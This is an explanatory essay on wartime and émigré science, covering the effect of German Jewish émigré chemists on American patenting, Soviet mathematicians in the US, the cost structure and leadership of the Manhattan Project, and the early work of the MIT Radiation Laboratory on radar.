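Committees of academics in London and New York raised money for salaries, and the exiles circulated the list of job-seekers that Waldinger later used in his research. Many also relied on friends who had already left. Richard Courant received letters asking for help "by the dozens". He found Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge and then helped him get a permanent post at the University of Kentucky, years before John joined him in New York.

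Becker and colleagues tested whether such contacts generally affected emigration. For each academic, they counted the Jewish colleagues in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 who had left Germany by the start of 1935. Academics had 11 such contacts on average. Ten more raised the chance of emigrating by 1939 by about 5 percentage points.

Well-connected academics may also have been better scientists, who would have found jobs abroad anyway. But the exemptions in the 1933 law made the timing of a colleague's dismissal depend largely on his war record and length of service, not on the ability of the people who had worked with him. When Becker and colleagues used only the departures that early dismissals could predict, they got almost the same result. The effect was larger for academics still in Germany in 1935. About 48% of them left by 1939, and ten more contacts abroad raised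 the chance of leaving by about 14 percentage points.

Contacts mattered less in the natural sciences than in the humanities and social sciences, probably because a foreign physicist could judge a candidate from his papers. Reputation also mattered, as academics in the top tenth of their subject were about 11 percentage points more likely to have left by 1939 than those in the bottom half. Some émigrés owed their escape to people they knew, so the group was not simply the best of German science.

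### Barriers to a career in America

Anyone who wanted to enter the United States needed sworn guarantees of support, usually from relatives there. After the war began, American officials also demanded large cash deposits, and barely a tenth of the Jews on the waiting lists could qualify. Robert Liefmann, an economist from Freiburg, had a position waiting at New York University, but the Nazis deported him to a camp in southern France, where he died.

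Émigré scientists often met antisemitism when they looked for work in America. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The historian Ute Deichmann found that American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists, and that they were more willing to take émigrés in fields where American invention was weak. This makes the émigrés' effect harder to measure, because weak fields may grow faster later or stay weak, with or without émigrés.

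### How economists measured the effect

The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb are the best-known émigrés, but much of their work was secret and they rarely patented it. Chemists patent far more of what they discover, so Moser and colleagues studied them instead. In the early 1930s, German and Austrian universities had 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 93 of them lost their posts. Twenty-six of those 93 later worked in the United States, and 13 of the 26 received a total of 157 American patents.

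The American patent office sorts inventions into classes, such as electrolysis. Moser and colleagues treated each class as a research field and selected the 166 in which at least one of the 535 chemists had received an American patent between 1920 and 1970. Among these chemists, émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of the fields, and only other German and Austrian chemists had patents in the remaining 106. They then counted American inventors' patents in each field, leaving out the émigrés' own.

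The comparison group was the fields of other German chemists, because Germans had led the world in chemistry and may have picked the most promising subjects. Comparing the émigrés' fields with all other fields could have made the émigrés seem responsible for growth that would have happened without them.

| Fields | Number of fields | American patents per field per year, 1920–32 | American patents per field per year, 1933–70 | Increase |
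|---|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 60 | 149 | 287 | 138 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 106 | 218 | 249 | 30 |

Patenting rose by about 108 more patents a year in the émigrés' fields than in the others. The difference fell to 75 when Moser and colleagues adjusted for each field's age, its number of foreign patents and agreements among companies to share patents. The comparison fields averaged 241 patents a year, so 75 extra patents is a 31% increase. The published version of the study, *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (2014), also reports 31%.

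### Could the émigrés have chosen growing fields?

After arriving in America, émigrés may have moved into fields that were already growing, so Moser and colleagues looked at the 48 fields in which dismissed chemists had held American patents before 1933. Those chemists had chosen their subjects before Hitler came to power, so they could not have been anticipating what would do well in America later. After 1933, American inventors produced about 58 more patents a year in these fields than in the others.

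A dismissed chemist's field was only about 34 percentage points more likely than other fields to become an émigré's field, because many of the dismissed went elsewhere or never patented again. If the émigrés caused the whole rise of 58, the effect in a field they actually entered must have been about three times as large:

58 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 170 extra patents a year, or 71%.

Moser and colleagues conclude that 31% is probably too low. They think British universities took many of the most prominent chemists and that prejudice kept others out of the best American fields. But the 71% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 23% to 118%, which includes 31%. Dividing by 0.34 would also triple any growth that the dismissed chemists' fields would have had without the émigrés. The check supports the claim that patenting rose because of the émigrés, but it provides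 little evidence of how much.

Patenting in the two groups of fields had moved roughly in parallel before 1933. But the result weakened when the economists accounted for each field's own earlier trend. Many of the effects for individual years were no longer statistically significant, and the estimates for the dismissed chemists' fields became smaller. The economists concede that their main figures for those fields may be too high.

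The timing is also a problem, because the gap was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, long after the émigrés arrived. By then the war had increased American spending on research. If that money went mainly to their fields, its effect would look like the émigrés' effect. Counting foreign patents helps account for worldwide breakthroughs but not for American spending.

The estimate is also very large for so few people. An extra 75 patents a year by Americans in each of 60 fields makes 4,500, or about 3,000 after allowing for patents that belong to more than one field. That is more than 100 a year for each of the 26 professors. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors represent a larger movement, which included at least 34 younger chemists who also went to America and patented mostly in the same fields. Even counting those chemists, each person would have to account for about 50 extra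 patents a year.

### New inventors and established ones

Moser and colleagues identified 210,410 Americans who had taken out a patent in the 166 fields before 1933. Those who had worked mainly in the émigrés' fields did no better afterwards than the others. In both groups, the chance of receiving a patent in a given year fell from about 10% to about 1.5%, mainly because three-quarters of these inventors only had one patent in their lives.

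The growth came from newcomers. Before 1933, an average of 116 Americans a year took out their first patent in each of the émigrés' fields, compared with 175 in each of the other fields. Afterwards, the average rose to 179 in the émigrés' fields and fell to 163 in the others. With the same adjustments as before, the émigrés' fields each gained 58 extra newcomers a year, about three-quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Biology departments that hire a star gain similarly, mostly through later recruits.

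Moser and colleagues take the newcomers as a sign that the émigrés increased American invention overall rather than just moving it between fields. This may be too optimistic, because if a young chemist chose an émigré's field over another field in the sample, that choice would enter the comparison twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. They found no increase in switching among inventors who already had patents, but nobody can tell from a first patent which field its inventor would otherwise have chosen.

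Joint patents give more direct evidence that the émigrés passed on their knowledge. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. The 154 people who in turn shared patents with those 47 went from 131 to 1,529. These numbers would have risen even if the émigrés had taught them nothing, because many of these people were just starting their careers and each needed at least one joint patent to be included. The two groups' later patents total about 2,100 over nearly forty years, less than one year's worth of the increase that the main estimate implies. If that estimate is right, the émigrés must have influenced many more people through teaching, publications and work for companies.

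### The Soviet mathematicians

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America in the 1990s had a very different effect. Soviet mathematicians had worked in isolation for decades and developed their own specialities. They published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them moved abroad, and 336 settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans already working there.

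Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet specialities, then compared Americans with heavy overlap to those without it. A perfect match reduced an American's output by about 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, around a third of the average. Few Americans matched that closely, so the typical loss was smaller.

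The quarter of Americans with the closest match also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. A mathematician with a perfect match was about 50% more likely to stop publishing in any given year than one with no match. Among those with less than ten years' experience, the risk was about three times as high. Borjas and Doran found the same pattern when they allowed each field its own trend, so a general decline in Soviet-style subjects does not explain it.

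Some Americans benefited. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when a Soviet visitor introduced him to work that helped. The few Americans who wrote papers with the Soviet newcomers avoided the fall in highly cited work but did not produce more of it than before. The newcomers' students also had more productive careers than other students at the same universities. But students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the newcomers' students gained. Overall, the Soviet mathematicians' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote.

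### Fixed posts and growing fields

The number of mathematics jobs in the United States barely grew when Soviet and eastern European mathematicians arrived. In 1991, citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union filled 13% of new faculty posts, and 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help employ Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

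Suppose a field has 100 posts, all held by Americans who each write one paper a year. Ten newcomers, who each write three papers a year, take ten of the posts. The field now produces 120 papers a year, but the Americans write 90 of them, down from 100. If the journals have space for only 100 papers and the newcomers still publish 30, the total cannot rise and the Americans publish 70.

Chemistry in the 1930s was less constrained in two ways. The patent office does not limit how many patents it grants, so one inventor's patent does not take a place that another needed. Chemists could also work in industry. Arnold Weissberger, for example, joined Kodak and patented photographic chemicals after British universities had turned him away. If a company expects an émigré's speciality to be profitable, it may hire Americans to work alongside him. If ten émigrés joined a field of 100 people and this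 led companies to create 20 more jobs for Americans, the émigrés would have increased the number of Americans in the field instead of displacing them.

The émigré chemists may also have displaced fewer people than the Soviet mathematicians did because there were not many of them and they worked in fields where Americans had patented relatively little before 1933. The Soviet mathematicians arrived in larger numbers and competed with Americans who had already built careers in the same specialities.

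## How much of the atomic bomb was owed to Los Alamos?

The émigré physicists Otto Frisch, from Austria, and Rudolf Peierls, from Germany, influenced the atomic bomb project before it had a laboratory. In March 1940 both were at the University of Birmingham in England. Physicists had known for about a year that a uranium atom can split, giving off energy and a few neutrons that may split other atoms. A bomb needs a piece of uranium large enough for this chain reaction to grow before the neutrons escape. It also needs uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest.

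Most physicists thought a bomb would take tons of uranium. According to the University of Birmingham, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone gave them some pure uranium-235, and they worked out the answer with a few rough calculations. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, reports that they estimated a bomb would need about one kilogram. This was too low, and a year later the British government's estimate was ten kilograms, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. The mistake did little harm, because even ten kilograms was at least a hundred times less than people had assumed, and a large factory might conceivably produce that much.

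Frisch and Peierls could not approach ministers directly, because Britain classed them as enemy aliens. They gave a six-page memorandum to the head of their department, Mark Oliphant, who passed it to Henry Tizard, a government adviser on air defence. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) they argued that Britain needed the weapon as a counter-threat even if it never used it. Britain already had a committee on atomic energy, but according to the Linda Hall Library it was about to disband when the memorandum arrived. Instead it continued under the code name MAUD and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible but very costly.

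Oliphant had sent the committee's findings to Washington around March 1941 and heard nothing. When he flew over in August, he found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had locked the reports in his safe, according to the Nuclear Museum. Oliphant then went to see leading American scientists, and his message reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records that Bush took the British findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October, without waiting for an American committee to finish checking them.

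Frisch and Peierls saved time, since somebody else would eventually have done the same calculation. Hiroshima came three years and ten months after Bush's meeting with Roosevelt. If the meeting had taken place six months later and everything else had taken as long, the first bomb would have been ready in early 1946, about three months after the date the Americans had set for invading Japan. Two people could make such a difference in 1940 because governments were still waiting for a reason to believe a bomb was possible and had not yet taken on the work of producing the uranium.

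### Where the money and the workers went

In September 1941, before the government had agreed to build anything, James Conant, a chemist and one of Bush's closest colleagues, warned that nothing significant would happen unless the country committed everything it had (Nuclear Museum, 2014). The table shows where the money eventually went. Brookings, a Washington think tank, took the figures from the project's official history.

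| Part of the project | Purpose | Spending to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | Mainly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | Work at other laboratories | $70 million | 4% |
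| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve method for running reactors | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% |

Plutonium, which nuclear reactors make from ordinary uranium, can also fuel a bomb. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the money went on the plants that produced the two bomb fuels, known as fissile material. One Oak Ridge plant cost seven times as much as Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of all spending went on construction and other startup costs, so the country was paying for a system that could keep making bombs.

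Much of the money paid for alternatives in case one method failed. Oak Ridge used three methods of separating uranium at once because nobody knew which would work best. The heavy water plants were built in case graphite, which the reactors used to slow neutrons, proved unsuitable. A poorer country would have had to choose one method without knowing whether it would work.

The workforce was divided just as unevenly. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was so high that roughly half a million people worked on it before the war ended, and about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month. Lee gives close to 75,000 workers for Oak Ridge at its height and almost 51,000 for Hanford. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) puts the staff of the Los Alamos laboratory at just over 2,200 in May 1945. About half of them were soldiers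 with technical training.

Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Congress in 1945 that he deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend they had done the job with their own hands. He said there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Niels Bohr had doubted before the war that anyone could build one without turning a whole country into a factory. When he saw the project, he reportedly told Edward Teller that the Americans had done so.

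Wellerstein thinks Los Alamos gets most of the attention partly because stories about brilliant physicists are more fun than stories about very large buildings. Secrecy also played a part. The government could publish the basic physics in 1945 because physicists around the world already knew it, but it kept the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering secret. The first official account therefore made the bomb look more like a triumph of physics than it was.

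### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. The laboratory mainly planned to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of fissile material into another. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer studied an alternative called implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the material from all sides. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of weapons engineering, gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed simpler. John von Neumann's visit late in 1943 persuaded Oppenheimer to take implosion more seriously.

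In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that a plutonium gun would not work. The plutonium from reactors contained a second form of the element that would start the reaction before the pieces had come together. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen. On 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun. According to the Department of Energy, implosion still seemed unlikely to work, and if it failed, the factories at Hanford would contribute nothing to the war.

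Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. He created one new division under the physicist Robert Bacher to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and another under the chemist George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Parsons remained responsible for the uranium gun and for making a bomb that an aircraft could carry. By July 1945 the two new divisions employed almost 35% of the staff.

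According to *Exploring the Plutonium Implosion Weapon* (2010), a chapter in a technical history of the laboratory, researchers ran seven experimental programmes side by side that autumn and winter, using different methods to study the same process. Many of these overlapped, and there were numerous failures. Theory was incomplete, so the researchers often relied on informed trial and error. After six months they were asking how to build an implosion bomb rather than whether they could.

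A university department, whose members choose their own problems, could not have changed course so quickly. But the laboratory had helped to create its own crisis. It had the idea of implosion from the start but neglected it for months, and Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along. Putting able people on the same site did not make them back the right method. They changed course when a measurement left them no choice, and they could do so quickly because Neddermeyer's small group had kept working on implosion.

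### Secrecy and the weekly colloquium

Nobody had planned a laboratory of this size. Oppenheimer first guessed that six scientists, with some support staff, might be enough. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, report that the first buildings were for a scientific staff of about a hundred. When the physicist Samuel Allison looked over an early organization chart, he asked where the shipping clerks were, and Oppenheimer replied that they weren't going to ship anything.

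General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. This policy, called compartmentalization, protected secrets, and Groves believed it also made people "stick to their knitting". Many of the scientists had encountered it in other war work and thought it slowed research, since people can't help solve another group's problem if they don't know about it.

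Hawkins and colleagues describe a compromise between the army and the scientists. The army built the laboratory on a remote plateau, fenced it and controlled what left the site, and in return the scientists could talk fairly freely inside. On paper the laboratory had a strict hierarchy, with groups of five to ten people inside divisions whose leaders reported to Oppenheimer. Several committees cut across this hierarchy, including a Governing Board of senior staff, which set policy, and a Coordinating Council, which included the group leaders.

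The colloquium was a weekly meeting for the scientific staff, where speakers described their group's work and problems. The theoretical physicist Hans Bethe proposed it in May 1943. Groves was disturbed when Oppenheimer used the first meeting to review the entire programme, so they agreed to admit only people with scientific degrees, which excluded most of the soldiers and technicians.

Accounts differ on how the colloquium helped. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, the physicist Ben Diven recalls that someone with no connection to a group would very often suggest something important. David Hawkins, a liaison officer there, wrote that the colloquium did less to provide information than to maintain a sense of common effort, and Groves said much the same. Both effects could matter in a place where people worked six days a week, but nobody recorded where each useful idea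 came from, so we cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

The laboratory divided into specialities despite its free discussion. In November 1943, seven months after it opened, Oppenheimer told the Governing Board that relations between the divisions had become a problem. In March 1945 he set up a committee under Allison to enforce deadlines. Parsons had asked for "ruthless, brutal people" who could crush opposition to decisions about the design. The laboratory needed much less open argument once it had chosen a method.

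### Oppenheimer's role

Many scientists personally credited Oppenheimer with the laboratory's success. Bethe said that Oppenheimer understood everything there, from the chemistry to the machine shop, and that nobody else understood nearly as much. Others recalled him appearing at a crucial experiment or settling a dispute by summing it up clearly.

Few people had expected this. Oppenheimer was a theorist who had never run anything large and had no Nobel Prize. One of his friends said he "couldn't run a hamburger stand". Groves had serious doubts too, but could find nobody better. Groves insisted on an experienced industrial physicist, Edward Condon, as Oppenheimer's deputy, but Condon resigned within weeks. In the summer of 1943 Oppenheimer told Bacher he could not go on, and Bacher replied that Oppenheimer had no choice because nobody else could do the job.

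Thorpe and Shapin argue that Oppenheimer's authority came partly from what the scientists needed him to be. At first he was happy to make Los Alamos a military laboratory and even took the physical examination to become an officer. Bacher and the physicist Isidor Rabi refused to work in a military laboratory, because scientists would not be free to criticize a superior officer. Oppenheimer gave way, and the laboratory stayed civilian. The physicists then depended on him to defend this arrangement against Groves, and he came to stand for the open, informal laboratory they wanted. They tended to credit him with the free discussion and blame others for the deadlines, which he left his deputies to enforce.

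Unlike a theory of inborn leadership, this account explains how a poor administrator could become an admired director in a few months. It is weaker on how much Oppenheimer sped up the work. The army forbade private diaries at Los Alamos, so almost all the evidence dates from after the bombs had worked. Some of it comes from around 1954, when the government withdrew his security clearance and his friends defended his character. Thorpe and Shapin acknowledge this but still think the stories reflect what people felt at the time.

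Neddermeyer called Oppenheimer an intellectual snob, and the physicist Emilio Segrè gave Groves much of the credit for handling difficult scientists well. The historian Thomas Hughes disputes the emphasis on academic science, pointing out that the Army Corps of Engineers had run huge construction projects before, and that companies such as Du Pont and General Electric already knew how to make scientists, engineers and managers work together. Hughes is right about the project as a whole, since the Corps and its contractors built the plants that took most of the money, but Groves could not have learned from their experience how to design a plutonium bomb.

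### What set the date of the first bombs?

The army dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Each bomb had a different bottleneck.

The uranium bomb used the gun method, and by late 1944 field tests had eased most doubts about it. Los Alamos then had to wait for uranium. On 7 August 1944 Groves had told the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945, and the army used it five days after that date. Such an accurate forecast is easier to make when the date depends on factory output than when it depends on a discovery. The laboratory was confident enough in the design to skip a full test. Lee gives Frisch some of the credit for this, because one of Frisch's experiments determined how much uranium the bomb needed.

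The design and the material for the plutonium bomb were ready at nearly the same time. Groves had promised implosion weapons by the end of June 1945 if the experiments succeeded, and the first one exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July. Hanford had delivered enough plutonium only early that summer, so finishing the design much earlier would have been of little use. Any delay in the design, however, would have delayed the weapon by about the same amount of time.

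If implosion had failed, the United States would probably still have bombed Hiroshima in August. By Groves's timetable, it would then have had only one or two more bombs by the end of the year. With implosion, it had a second bomb three days later, and Groves expected another within about two weeks. The work at Los Alamos after the crisis therefore affected the number of bombs much more than the date of the first.

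By the same reasoning, the delays of 1941 were more serious than they look. A physicist can sometimes make up five lost months by working harder or having a better idea, but it is much more difficult to make up five months in building a plant that cost half a billion dollars. While the British reports sat in Briggs's safe, the government was losing time on plant construction, which became the slowest step of the project.

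### Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union

Only the American effort produced a bomb during the war. Three other countries also had excellent physicists.

| Country | Began an industrial-scale programme | First working reactor | First bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1946 | 1949 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1947 | 1952 |
| Germany | Never in the war | None in the war | None |

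Wellerstein thinks German scientists were not far behind in their basic understanding, although they were wrong about several things. Their programme never moved from the laboratory to industry, and he considers this far more important than whether Werner Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. He also says in the Nuclear Museum's interviews that the work was scattered among many small teams with no central direction.

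Graphite is an example of the harm this did. Impure graphite ruined physicists' experiments in both countries. The Americans consulted chemists, who traced the problem to boron and other impurities, and then obtained purer graphite. The Germans gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could obtain only in small amounts from a plant in Norway that saboteurs attacked. Larry Bartell, a veteran of the American project, blames the arrogance of German physicists who thought they could do without chemists and engineers. But he was a wartime opponent, and the lack of central direction may have mattered as much.

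The Nazis had also driven out many people who might have helped Germany, including Bethe, Frisch and Peierls. But even with its best physicists, Germany would have struggled, because the United States, which was far richer and out of reach of bombers, had not finished its own bomb when Germany surrendered in May 1945. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they were probably right about their own country.

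Britain is a better test of what talent could achieve without factories, because it had lost few scientists and gained many from Germany. In 1940 and 1941 its physicists were ahead of the Americans in theory and experiment. In October 1941 Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to send an unenthusiastic reply, and by mid-1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and no longer needed an equal partner.

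Britain eventually sent about thirty scientists to Los Alamos, and almost a third of those who stayed long term led research groups. The official American history called the British contribution "in no sense vital". Lee agrees that the United States would have built the bomb without them but thinks they contributed far out of proportion to their numbers. After the war one of them, William Penney, led the design of Britain's own bomb. Even with people who had worked on the first one, Britain took more than five years to build it after committing to industrial production.

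The Soviet Union had even better information. According to the Department of Energy, internal British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet spies to the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German émigré in the British group at Los Alamos, later passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists based their first bomb closely on it. As a member of the scientific staff, Fuchs could join its discussions, so the free exchange that helped the laboratory also helped him spy. Groves therefore had a stronger case for compartmentalization than his critics admitted.

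After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. It employed around 600,000 people in total, about as many as the American project, and many of the Soviet workers were prisoners. Although the Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and had a detailed description of one, they did not test theirs until August 1949. Espionage probably saved them time on design, but they still had to find enough uranium and build the reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium, in a country devastated by the war.

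Soviet physicists were also capable of designing a bomb, since in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful one of their own. A country with good physicists and huge resources could evidently do without the particular people at Los Alamos, at least once it knew that a bomb was possible. The Americans had started without that knowledge, and nobody could have assured Roosevelt in 1942 that the money would not be wasted.

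### What a 4% share of the budget means

In the official history, Hawkins and colleagues described Los Alamos as small beside the other parts of the project but wrote that the success of the whole undertaking depended on it. If the laboratory had failed, the $1.6 billion that the government spent at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have produced no weapon.

Without Oak Ridge and Hanford, in turn, the laboratory would have had excellent designs but no uranium-235 or plutonium to put in them. Since each part was necessary, it is more useful to ask which one was delaying the work at a given time. In early 1945, ten more physicists at Los Alamos would have done nothing for the uranium bomb, while faster separation at Oak Ridge would have made it ready sooner. For the plutonium bomb in the autumn of 1944, extra explosives experts would probably have helped more than another reactor.

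The factories were harder for other countries to copy than the laboratory. Britain or Germany could have found $74 million for a laboratory, but neither could spare over $1.5 billion for factories in the middle of a war. This helps to explain why the United States built the bomb first, even though it was not first with the central idea.

But the budget understates what the scientists were worth. Los Alamos paid their salaries for about two years and benefited from training they had already received at universities such as Göttingen, Berlin and Cambridge. It also didn't have to outbid other employers, because many scientists came out of interest and fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Hawkins and colleagues report that the hardest part of recruiting was finding enough technical and administrative staff, who had less reason to accept life behind a fence in the desert.

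The 4% does not represent all the science either. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the method behind one of the two largest separation plants at Oak Ridge, and the reactors at Hanford grew out of Fermi's and Wigner's work in Chicago. The factories were expensive because of their size, but they could not have existed without research as original as anything at Los Alamos. Exceptional scientists were working in at least three places, and the project did not need to gather them all in one.

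A better design could also produce more bombs from the factories' output, because an implosion bomb needs less fissile material than a gun-type bomb. After the test in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium from the bomb later dropped on Hiroshima to make several implosion bombs. Wellerstein, answering a reader's question, says that Groves refused because the change would take time and he wanted the bomb delivered as fast as possible.

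## How did the MIT Radiation Laboratory develop radar so fast?

In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, which produced short radio waves with far more power than any earlier source. That autumn a British mission showed one to the Americans, who set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build radar around it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratory designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war.

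### Why radar needed short waves

A radar set sends out brief pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay gives the distance, since an object 1,000 yards away returns an echo after about six millionths of a second. The antenna gives the direction, because it sends the pulses out in a beam and the echo is strongest when the beam points at the target. A narrow beam fixes the direction more precisely and can tell apart two targets that are close together. Its width depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

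beam width (in radians) ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna width

Early British airborne sets used waves 1.5 metres long. At that wavelength, a beam about 6 degrees wide needs an antenna about 15 metres wide. With 10-centimetre waves, an antenna one metre wide produces the same beam and fits in the nose of a bomber.

The difficulty was producing enough power. A pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Detecting an aircraft twice as far away takes 16 times the power. The best American tube for 10-centimetre waves produced about one watt. Bell Labs tested the British magnetron and measured about 15 kilowatts. All else being equal, 15,000 times the power gives about 11 times the range.

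In a cavity magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle inside a copper block with hollows cut into it. As the electrons sweep past the openings, the hollows resonate, like a bottle when someone blows across its neck. The size of the hollows sets the wavelength of the microwaves produced.

Able people had already tried to develop radar using short radio waves, called microwaves, without a powerful enough source. The US Army's Signal Corps experimented with microwaves in the early 1930s, but it could detect ships only up to 3,000 feet away and had given up by 1936. In the summer of 1940, Alfred Loomis, a financier with his own physics laboratory, headed a government Microwave Committee whose members included Ernest Lawrence and representatives of the largest electrical companies. Despite its talent and money, the committee ran into the same problem.

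The Americans started from something that another country had already made to work, as the Soviet bomb designers did after 1945. After the fall of France, Britain offered its military secrets in exchange for American ones, and Henry Tizard led the mission that brought the magnetron to Washington. An American official history later called the device "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". The visitors could also tell the Americans that the method worked, because British researchers had used a magnetron to track aircraft in August.

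### The first two months

Loomis's committee wanted one central laboratory staffed by physicists. Frank Jewett of Bell Labs offered space in its Manhattan buildings, but Loomis and Vannevar Bush preferred a university. Lawrence recruited people who had built particle accelerators, because accelerators, like radar, use powerful high-frequency radio waves. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, became director, and Isidor Rabi came from Columbia with two of his students. MIT covered the costs until government money caught up in mid-1941, and Bonvillian says Loomis also paid some of the costs himself.

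The group held its first meeting on 11 November 1940, with about 20 scientists on the staff. They divided the radar set into parts, such as the antenna, the receiver and the circuits that made the pulses. A separate section worked on each part, and another put the parts together. On 4 January 1941 a set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from the Boston skyline.

That set used one antenna to send and another to receive, which was impossible in an aircraft. A single antenna needs a switch that shields the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse, then lets in the echo a few millionths of a second later. Jim Lawson had one working by 10 January. He was one of the few staff members with long experience in amateur radio, so practical skill probably mattered as much here as brilliance in physics. In March the equipment flew in a bomber and detected surfaced submarines three miles away, a use the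 laboratory had not originally prioritized.

Getting the equipment into service took much longer. *Radar*, the government's 1945 account from the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, records that the armed forces received no microwave sets for operational use in 1941. The radar they installed that year used longer waves and came from the Army's and Navy's own research. Microwave ground sets were first used in combat in North Africa in November 1942, two years after the laboratory opened.

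### From 30 physicists to almost 4,000 people

DuBridge had half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. After Pearl Harbor, he estimated it would need 3,000 people, six times its existing staff, to take radar from research through production to use in the field. Some company representatives on the Microwave Committee objected that the laboratory was taking over industry's work, but Loomis argued that it had to follow its designs through, and the committee backed him.

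The staff passed 1,000 by the end of 1942 and peaked at 3,897 in August 1945, though MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later MIT centre for military electronics, puts the peak at 3,500. Only 1,189 of the 3,897 were scientists and engineers, about as many as at Los Alamos. The others included technicians, mechanics, draftsmen and secretaries.

Research at the laboratory cost about $100 million over the war. The radar that industry built to its designs was worth an estimated $1.35 billion to $1.5 billion, with the higher figure coming from MIT News. The laboratory's research was therefore about 6% or 7% of the combined cost, not much more than Los Alamos's 4% share of the bomb project's cost.

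In March 1942 DuBridge had to decide how to organize the larger staff. Edward Bowen, a member of the British mission, proposed three independent units for land, sea and air, each making its own components. The component researchers objected that they would lose the practical feedback of seeing their parts in use. DuBridge created some divisions for components and others for complete systems, so that the two kinds had to cooperate. He and his Steering Committee chose the strongest scientists first and built divisions around them. The committee met weekly to set priorities but left the research teams to decide how to do the work.

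The armed forces gave the laboratory resources that a university could not. By 1945 they kept 95 aircraft for its flight tests, and about fifty officers visited every day to discuss what the services needed. DuBridge later wrote that the staff studied the progress of the war and tried to foresee what equipment it would require, instead of waiting for requests. This often meant strenuous "selling" to military agencies.

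Manufacturing was harder than the physicists had expected, because copies of a prototype often did not perform like the original. Companies had to learn microwave techniques from the laboratory's staff. One company, a maker of car locks, became the armed forces' supplier of waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves. While factories prepared for mass production, a separate model shop built small batches by hand. These rush orders came to more than $30 million worth of equipment between 1943 and 1945. Scientists often travelled with the sets to install them and train the crews.

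### The SCR-584 anti-aircraft radar

One of the laboratory's original tasks was to improve anti-aircraft fire. In 1940, American gunners used searchlights to find bombers and tracked them by hand. British and Canadian researchers planned to add microwave radar to manual tracking. A team under the physicist Louis Ridenour, which included Ivan Getting, wanted a radar that would track an aircraft automatically.

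In their method, the beam points slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and rotates around it. If the aircraft is on the axis, the echo has the same strength throughout each turn. If the aircraft is above the axis, the echo is strongest when the beam swings upwards. This difference drives motors that tilt the antenna up until the echo is steady.

The team mounted its antenna on a motor-driven gun turret that General Electric had developed for bombers. Boston had too little air traffic for testing, so a Harvard geologist flew his own small plane around Cambridge. On 31 May 1941 the radar tracked an aircraft automatically for the first time.

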